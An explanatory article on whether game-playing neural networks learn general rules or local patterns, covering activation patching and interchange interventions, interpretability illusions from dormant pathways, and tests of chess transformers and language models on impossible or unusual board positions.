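Both sides can agree that the network has a world model in the sense defined by Li and colleagues, because it represents the board and uses that representation. Whether it has also learned a general rule for legal moves is a separate question. If the list of local rules is complete, no edited 8-by-8 board can settle that question, because the list and the general rule give the same answer on every such board.

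### Inputs that would separate a list from a rule

On a 10-by-10 board, the general rule is unchanged, but the list of patterns grows from 1,036 to 2,256. A network that had stored only the smaller list would miss legal moves that depend on the other 1,220. No one appears to have tested the Othello network this way, and a direct test isn't possible because the network has no token for a square such as A9.

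Other systems accept boards of different sizes. After further training, the game-playing networks in *AlphaViT* (2024) applied what they had learned on small boards to larger ones. That training could have supplied the missing patterns, so the result doesn't show whether the networks had learned a general rule. A cleaner experiment would give a network separate tokens for rows and columns, train it on smaller boards, and test it on a larger one without further training.

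Experimenters could also withhold a pattern on the ordinary board. They could remove every game in which a player can play on A1 by capturing six discs along the top row, and then create that position by editing the activations. The training games would still contain the same pattern along the other edges. A network with a general rule should predict that A1 is legal, while one with a separate entry for each square should not. When Li and colleagues withheld every game that opened at C5, the remaining games very likely still contained almost all the local patterns.

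The four center squares are a natural place to run this test. Their 76 patterns never occur in ordinary games, but an experimenter can create them by erasing a center disc. The original network has no tokens for those squares, but the networks in *MetaOthello* do, and some of them also trained on a variant in which players can move there under a different rule. The paper does not report testing whether these networks apply Othello's capturing rule to an emptied center square.

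Edits to the board bypass the rules that update it, but impossible move lists would test those rules. Suppose a player makes a move on A4 that is illegal because it captures nothing. If the network still follows the capturing rule, it should add the disc and leave the others unchanged. The local rule from the 2024 report would instead shift B4, C4 and D4 toward one player's color whenever B4 and C4 are occupied. In ordinary games, later layers correct such mistakes, but they may not after a move that never occurs in training.

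Cao and colleagues studied move lists of this kind, with illegal moves that landed on occupied squares, captured nothing or came out of turn. Linear probes could distinguish all three from legal moves. A simpler detector, which needed no labeled examples, measured how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments tested whether a detector could identify illegal moves from the activations, but not whether the network's next predictions follow the rules on the resulting board.

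## Edits that push a network outside its natural activations

An Othello board with two disconnected blocks of discs is an impossible state of the game. A network can also be in an impossible state, with a set of activations that no input produces. The two are easy to confuse because experimenters create impossible boards by editing activations, but even an edit that encodes an ordinary board can produce activations that no game would.

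No legal game leads to an unreachable board, so an edit that represents one has to move the network away from its natural activations to some degree. The later layers may then pick out legal moves with the same neurons, working in the same way, as on ordinary boards. Or the edit may switch on parts of the network that ordinary games never activate, and those parts may happen to favor the right moves. The predictions look the same in both cases, but they are evidence about how the network normally plays only in the first case.

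### Patching activations from one input into another

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses this example to explain *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on the first sentence and saves one component's activations, then runs it on the second sentence with that component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

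A component usually carries many properties at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. Let h₁ be the activations from the first sentence, h₂ those from the second, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activations are

h₂ + (v·h₁ − v·h₂) v.

This gives the second run the first run's value along v and leaves everything else alone.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a suitable direction automatically. Researchers start with a hypothesis about a variable the network uses, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. They patch along a trial direction between many pairs of sentences and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjust the direction by gradient descent until the outputs match the hypothesis. The *interchange accuracy* is the share of patches that produce the predicted output, preferably measured on new pairs.

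DAS optimizes its edit to produce the right output, so that output alone is weak evidence that the network normally uses the edited direction. The Othello edits gave stronger evidence in this respect because they targeted the board state decoded by a probe, without using the list of legal moves on the edited board.

### Why mixing ordinary activations can give an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can leave the natural range even when it only combines ordinary values. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the natural pairs fill a disc of radius r around a center c. Take two points in the disc, c + (u₁, u₂) and c + (w₁, w₂). A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives

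c + (u₁, w₂), which lies √(u₁² + w₂²) from the center.

If the first point is on the right edge of the disc, at c + (r, 0), and the second is on the top edge, at c + (0, r), the mixture is c + (r, r). Its distance from the center is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther out than the edge.

Each coordinate of the mixed point is within its own ordinary range, and only the combination is new. Grant and colleagues also show that a convex region avoids this problem only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. There is no obvious reason for natural activations to form such a box. In their tests on language models, three common methods, including DAS, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

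### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edit can push activations outside their natural range without affecting the computation that the experimenter wants to explain. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence *harmless*. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may create a pair that no input produces, but it doesn't change the sum or anything computed from it. In general, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh, so adding d to the activations h doesn't change that layer's result.

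A *pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and so misleads the experimenter about the normal mechanism. In an example from the same paper, four activations feed three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural activation patterns. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the average A pattern minus the average B pattern, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

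| Activations (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First natural B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit changes the answer to A, as intended, but it does so through unit 3, which is zero for every natural pattern. Natural A patterns produce that answer through unit 1 or unit 2. If the experimenter moves the edited point to the closest point between the two natural A patterns, unit 3 becomes zero and the answer returns to B. An experimenter who checked only the answer would have thought the edit succeeded.

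This is a problem for claims about how the network normally arrives at A, because the edit shows only that adding a certain vector can change the answer to A.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context value that favors it. Without the edit, the network never answers C while this value is below 1. After the edit, it answers A when the value is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

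### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem two years earlier, with an even smaller network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = x.

The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but *dormant*, meaning it never varies on natural inputs. Only the third transmits information from the input to the output.

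Suppose an experimenter patches from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that combines the first two activations equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch of x should also produce 5, but here the third activation hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected activation and affected the output through the dormant one.

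Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by keeping track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They ran DAS on the *residual stream*, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, and on a block of neurons in a middle layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output.

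The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured in log-odds. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the patch.

| What the patch replaced | Block with little role in the task | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
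| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. In the block, the patch lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole block slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the DAS direction had created a pathway through the block that the model doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion, and they expect such directions to be common in blocks that sit between two components that communicate. DAS found an effective direction even when they gave the block random weights.

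Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that in the small network, even the third activation, which accounts for all of the output, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) contains the part (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

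That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length 1, and if the remaining part is rescaled to that length, the third activation keeps its full effect and passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one combination of the three activations reaches the output. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block outputs 768 numbers.

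Wu and colleagues also question whether the GPT-2 result was a success. The patch in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also note that the log-odds measure can exaggerate an edit's effect. If an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure gives about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this concern in their own paper, arguing that several components usually share a job like this one, so a single component that consistently removes half of the preference is important, and three of them together would change the answer.

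A second experiment changed facts that a larger GPT-2 model recalled, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The DAS patches often succeeded completely, but Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply force one answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested directions on new names and sentence templates. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

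The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the phenomenon. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about how networks represent information, because natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in the small network are artificial, since choosing different axes for the hidden activations would swap those roles. For GPT-2, they rely on earlier evidence about which components the model uses.

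An edit to a component can therefore produce the predicted change even when replacing the whole component does not, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses that mechanism. The early evidence comes from a few tasks in two GPT-2 models, so it gives little indication of how often this happens.

### Planting silent pathways

Detectors for edits that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to test, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which edits those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

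Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than u·x on every test prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit turns on and influences the answer. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off and rerun the edit. If the answer flipped, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

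The experiments covered 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. In three types of pathway, the planted units write directly to the output, drive one existing neuron, or drive 64 of them, and individual neurons become active in ways they never are on ordinary prompts. The fourth type drives 128 neurons but keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual, as with the point (r, r), which lies outside the disc even though both its coordinates are ordinary.

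### Distance fails, and a downstream test works better

An obvious way to find suspect edits is to measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked a random edit that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine success, with 0.5 being chance.

Two standard measures of distance at the edited site scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, and never above 0.62 on either task. A score below 0.5 means that edits working through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. So an experimenter who trusts an edit because it stayed close to natural activations could be wrong.

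Their own test looks at what happens after the edit, in four steps.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the usual range of each later neuron, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the edited computation and note the answer and its margin, the difference between the scores of the two possible answers.
3. Run it again, but force every later neuron into the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer.
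4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the typical margin on ordinary prompts.

If the edit works through ordinary computation, forcing neurons to stay within their normal ranges should make little difference. If it depends on neurons behaving in ways they normally don't, much of the margin disappears. A harmless divergence scores zero because it doesn't change the later neurons.

A variant first moves each layer's activations toward a pattern formed from the 30 most similar natural activations, so it can also correct unusual combinations. The table shows detection scores for successful edits. Visible pathways are the three types in which single neurons behave unusually.

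| Model and task | Distance at the site, visible pathways | Forced ranges, visible pathways | Forced ranges, in-range pathway | Variant, in-range pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
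| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Visible pathways score high partly because Liu and Chen planted exactly the kind of activity that the test measures. They treat those results as a sanity check. The in-range pathway is the harder test, and forced ranges usually detect it poorly. The variant helps in most of the larger models, but no detector was reliably better than chance on "he" or "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

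The planted pathways also affected what DAS found. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task. On the "is" or "are" task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange accuracy therefore does not guarantee that DAS has found the normal mechanism.

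In GPT-2, Liu and Chen largely corrected this by penalizing DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that came mainly through visible pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly through the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

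### What happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen applied the test with forced ranges to models they hadn't modified. They counted a success as suspect if it lost more than a typical margin.

For standard methods, including full patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring for edits similar to those tested.

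The exception came from a restricted form of DAS, which can't use the direction that ordinary DAS finds or the directions in which natural activations vary most. When Liu and Chen excluded only one of these high-variance directions, 49 of 154 successes (32%) were suspect in Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task. When they excluded four, 47 of 155 (30%) were. On "he" or "she", the shares were 14% and 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.8%, because the restriction pushes the search away from where the real signal most likely is. Restricted DAS also doesn't always find suspect routes. In Pythia-6.9B with one high-variance direction excluded, none of its 2,232 successes was suspect, probably because the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

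Liu and Chen call the Qwen2.5-7B cases only candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Forcing neurons into their usual ranges can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the estimate. The test covers only one kind of neuron at the last position in the text, so it misses pathways that run through other positions or through attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions.

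In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used the in-range pathway. The low rates are therefore good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

### Checks for an edited-state experiment

The evidence an experimenter needs depends on what the edit is meant to prove. An edit that works reliably on boards not used to design it is enough to show that a represented board can control a network's predictions. To show that the network normally chooses moves this way, the experimenter also has to examine how the edit works.

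Makelov and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream, because all the information that later layers receive at a given position passes through it. The Othello researchers edited activations there, so a dormant pathway like the one found in GPT-2's block is less likely. Wherever experimenters make the edit, they should fit it on some examples, test it on others, and report both how often the output changed and how far its probability moved.

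Edits that encode reachable boards can serve as a control. The experimenter can find a real game that leads to the same board and compare how later neurons respond to the edit and to the game. If the responses are similar, the editing method becomes more credible on unreachable boards, where no real game is available for comparison. Grant and colleagues use a related idea during DAS training, when they pull the edited activations toward the average of natural ones that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy, as long as the pull was weak. They warn that hidden pathways may remain even when the divergence is smaller.

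Forcing later neurons into their usual ranges is a more direct check, but the results need careful interpretation on impossible boards. In the earlier example with the recolored disc on E4, every pattern that made a move legal also occurs in ordinary games. Neurons that detect those patterns should stay within their usual ranges, so a large loss of margin would be a warning. On a much stranger board, the same loss would be harder to interpret, because a network that correctly applies a general rule might need activations outside those ranges. The method would also need some adaptation, since Liu and Chen designed it for choices between two answers and an Othello board usually has several legal moves.

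The experimenter should also repeat the edit in many contexts, such as different games and stages of play, because some side effects appear only in some of them. A negative result means little unless the test could have found a problem. The experimenter can check which kinds of wrong mechanism the test detects by planting both visible and in-range pathways in a copy of the network.

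## A chess model on positions that cannot arise

If a network reads the state directly, as the chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested in October 2025 does, an experimenter can present an impossible state without editing activations. Any unusual activations are then the network's own response to the board.

The network is a Transformer with 270 million parameters, and its design and training data come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The data consist of about 528 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Stockfish searches through many possible continuations, but the network outputs a move without searching. It gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the researchers count the most probable one as its choice, whether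 or not it is legal.

The training data excluded the 0.43% of positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions arise only when a player promotes a pawn. The filter doesn't remove every position with a promoted piece, because a player who loses a queen and then promotes a pawn to a new one still has only one queen. The network was therefore trained on some positions with promoted pieces, but on none where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start.

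### Which boards a game could reach

Three of the test sets consist of positions with surplus pieces or same-colored bishops. These are excluded states, since they all come from real games.

In another set, a White king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights face a lone Black king. White begins a game with two rooks, two knights and eight pawns, so every extra rook or knight uses up a pawn. A board with r rooks and n knights can arise only if

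(r − 2) + (n − 2) ≤ 8, or r + n ≤ 12.

Four rooks and fifteen knights would take 15 promotions, and a side has only eight pawns, so no game can produce them. Two rooks and eight knights take only six, so the count does not rule them out. Of the 39 possible combinations, 18 need more than eight promotions. If all combinations were equally common, about 46% of the boards would be unreachable for this reason alone. Others may be unreachable for different reasons. For instance, Black's king must have made the last move, and there may be no square it could have come from.

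The remaining sets use shuffled starting positions. In Chess960, a popular variant, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 orders, with Black's order mirroring White's. Players can reach only three of the 959 nonstandard starts through ordinary play. While all the pawns stand on their starting squares, only the knights can leave the home rank. Once a knight has left, the rook beside it can move to the empty square, and the knight can return to the corner. The bishops, queen and king cannot move. Players can therefore only swap a rook and knight on one wing or both, and they lose the right to castle with any rook that moves. The 956 unreachable starts still look much more normal than a board with fifteen knights.

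Each test set contains about 1,000 boards. The last two columns show how often the network's move was Stockfish's top move and how often it was among Stockfish's top ten. The top-ten figures cover only boards with at least ten legal moves.

| Test set | Can a game reach it? | Legal moves | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | Yes | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | Yes | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
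| Puzzles with surplus pieces or same-colored bishops | Yes, but excluded from training | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with surplus pieces | Yes, but excluded | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Other positions with same-colored bishops | Yes, but excluded | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | Only three | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Starts shuffled without Chess960's restrictions | No | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
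| Knights and rooks | Some | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network keeps following the rules well on boards unlike any in its training, but adapts its strategy less well. The later conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, draws the same distinction.

### Baselines for the legal-move rates

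The score on Chess960 starts is less impressive when compared with that of a program that would always move the pawn on d2 to d4. This move is always legal because the pawns start on their usual squares, and it matches Stockfish's first choice on 150 of the 959 boards (15.6%).

The network's behavior was close to this. It moved the pawn on c2 or d2 forward two squares on 695 boards, made some other pawn move on 156, and made a knight move on 74. That leaves 34 boards, which matches the number of illegal moves. So when the network did not move a pawn, its choice was illegal in 34 of 108 cases. It may have played memorized opening moves, such as a knight from g1 to f3 on a board with no knight on g1, but the study doesn't list the illegal moves. The 96.5% rate of legal moves is therefore poor evidence that the network applied the rules to the new arrangement.

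The boards with knights and rooks are a better test because there is no familiar move to fall back on. A move picked at random from the network's 1,968 options would be legal about 3% of the time. A more demanding baseline is a program that moves knights correctly but ignores which squares its own pieces occupy. On an average board, with nine knights and three rooks, roughly 80% of its knight moves would be legal, and the rest would land on White pieces. The network scored 90.2%, which suggests that it usually took its own pieces into account.

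The study doesn't report separate results for boards that pass and fail the material count. But if 46% of the boards fail it, and all 98 illegal moves were made on those boards, the network still made a legal move on about 79% of them. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't choose moves by looking them up in a table of whole positions.

Local rules could explain the result, however. There are 336 possible knight moves on a chessboard. On these boards, each is legal if there is a White knight on the starting square and no White piece on the destination, because a lone Black king cannot otherwise restrict White's knights. A network could learn all 336 conditions from ordinary games with one or two knights. As with the patterns in Othello, a complete list would give the same answers as a general rule. The test is also easier than it looks, because dozens of moves are legal and the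 network needs to find only one.

### Moves that expose the king

On the puzzles with surplus pieces or same-colored bishops, the network made four illegal moves, all with a *pinned* piece. A pinned piece stands between its own king and an enemy piece, so moving it would expose the king to capture. In one case, the network moved Black's queen to a square where it would have given checkmate, but the move exposed Black's king to White's queen. There was a pinned piece on 342 of the 1,000 boards, so the network made this mistake on 1.2% of those 342. Four errors in 1,000 are too few to show that these puzzles were harder for the network than the ordinary ones, where it made no illegal moves.

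Pins cannot explain the 98 errors on the boards with knights and rooks, since Black has no piece that can pin a White one. Those errors must be more basic, such as moving a piece the wrong way, landing on another White piece or putting White's king next to Black's.

Protecting the king is harder to learn from local patterns than moving a piece, because a piece across the board can make an otherwise normal move illegal. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this part of the rules by training small language models on chess games with the training signal removed wherever a player had to respond to *check*, an attack on the king. A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

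But the model could still pick good replies. On boards with at least two legal replies, it ranked the move actually played highest among them 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. So a model can be good at choosing among legal moves while often failing to exclude illegal ones, which is the reverse of what Mészáros and colleagues found.

In a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games with no checks. They then tested the models on pairs of positions with the king in check, where one move was legal only in the first position and another only in the second. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move in both. The largest model did prefer it in both for 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models. The models trained without checks had therefore learned part of the rule about check, perhaps because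 players in those games still avoided moving pinned pieces or moving the king into an attack.

Another result suggests that the models learned separate rules for different kinds of check. A player can't block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. When Marosi and Antal trained a model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, the probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% on other knight checks. On boards where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%. If the model had learned that the king must never stay under attack, it should have improved on both.

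The choice of training positions can also affect how often a model makes legal moves. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained versions of a 25-million-parameter model on different collections of positions and tested them on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of position, but the first collection was also over 200 times larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of position from that of quantity.

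### Why the best move is harder than a legal one

An ordinary position has about 30 legal moves, only one of which is Stockfish's first choice. Whether a move is legal depends only on the moving piece, the squares on its path and the safety of the king. The best move depends on how the game could continue, which Stockfish works out by searching. A network that answers without searching has to rely on associations between arrangements of pieces and good moves, and fewer of those associations are likely to hold on a strange board.

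Agreement with Stockfish is also an imperfect measure of quality. On 100 ordinary positions, the newer version of Stockfish used as the judge chose the same move as the older version used for the training data only 63% of the time. The network's 56.3% on ordinary positions is close to that rate.

Some of the drop to about 30% may also come from the type of position. A player with three queens can often win in several ways, and choosing one winning move over another does not affect the result. In the puzzles, which have only one good move, agreement fell slightly, from 70.5% to 67.7%. Starting positions are an extreme case because they have many good moves. The network matched Stockfish's first choice on 22.7% of Chess960 starts, but its move was in the top ten on 88.8%, partly because there are at most 20 legal moves.

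The experiment has no control like the one in Amidar, where Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on the edited boards. A second chess network trained on the unfiltered data would have shown how much of the drop came from removing the positions from training and how much from the positions themselves.

On the boards with knights and rooks, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time and was among its top ten 13.8% of the time. Random legal play would score about 1.5% and 15%, since these boards have roughly 65 legal moves on average. The results therefore give no sign that the network could tell Stockfish's preferred moves from other legal ones. The network might still win from these positions, because White is so far ahead that many moves win.

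### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish and against people and programs on Lichess. The network played standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. Lichess calculates a separate rating for each variant, based on results and the strength of opponents.

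| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the engine tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Share of points in the engine tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The network finished third of six players in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. But its Lichess ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal. The researchers suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings, so a shuffled start weakens them too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any start. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a smaller network of the same design was rated 2054 in standard blitz chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

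In the tournament, Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the network took over. As the pieces leave the home rank, many of the resulting positions could also arise in a standard game, so the 99.36% is not a score on impossible boards.

Horde changes the aim of the game as well as the board, so either change could cause a poor result. The network won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It may have done better as Black because capturing pieces is useful in standard chess too, so it could make progress without recognizing the new goal. Applying a changed rule is a separate ability. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, tests it with a variant in which each capture also removes neighboring pieces.

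### Chess-GPT and the list of moves

A chess network that reads only the moves of a game has to work out the board from them. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies one such network, Chess-GPT, which reads games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. The larger version has 50 million parameters and was trained on games from a set of 16 million played by people on Lichess. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

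Karvonen had the model play the weakest level of Stockfish, both from the normal start and after 20 random opening moves. The random openings cut its win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. These positions are reachable, since the random moves were legal, but few players would produce them.

The drop may be a failure to generalize, but Karvonen offers another explanation in the post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*: a model that predicts what players will do next should predict weak moves after an opening that only weak players would choose. A probe Karvonen had trained to distinguish games by low-rated and high-rated players classified 99.4% of the randomly opened games as low-rated play.

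To test the explanation, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations during play. The win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, which reversed half of the drop from the normal game. In the normal game, the same kind of edit raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Much of the drop therefore came from the network imitating weak players rather than from an inability to play the positions. The cause of the other half is unclear, because the edit is crude and may not bring out everything the network can do.

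This explanation doesn't apply to the network of Mészáros and colleagues, which trained on Stockfish's best move in every position, even when the players had reached it through bad play. Its poor choices on strange boards are therefore better evidence of a limit on what it learned.

Karvonen also edited the board that Chess-GPT represents. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and erased it by subtracting the direction for that piece on that square. The edited network then produced five moves. Of these, 92.0% were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited network, which usually moved the missing piece. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength in each case, the rate rose to about 98%, which is an upper bound because the search used knowledge of which moves were legal.

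Most of these boards could probably arise in another game in which the piece was captured. The edit therefore tests whether the represented board can override the list of moves, not how the network handles an impossible position. The remaining illegal moves (8%) may also come from the edit, because erasing one pawn made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

### Language models on scrambled boards

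General-purpose language models have seen a great deal of chess, but nobody outside the companies that train them knows exactly which positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) works around this by comparing three kinds of position: those from openings that occur in at least 1,000 master games, those reached after ten random moves by each side, and those made by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. The scattered positions use only the pieces in a normal chess set, so counting pieces can't show that any are impossible, and they probably include both reachable and unreachable positions.

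The table gives the share of moves that were legal on 500 positions of each kind. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and target square, and the other figures are for moves in standard chess notation.

| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
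| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% |

Claude's low score on scattered boards is partly an artifact of the length limit. It began many answers with free-form reasoning and hit the limit on 40% of these boards. Those cut-off answers counted as failures unless they already contained a legal move. Without them, Claude's legal-move rate was 45.7%.

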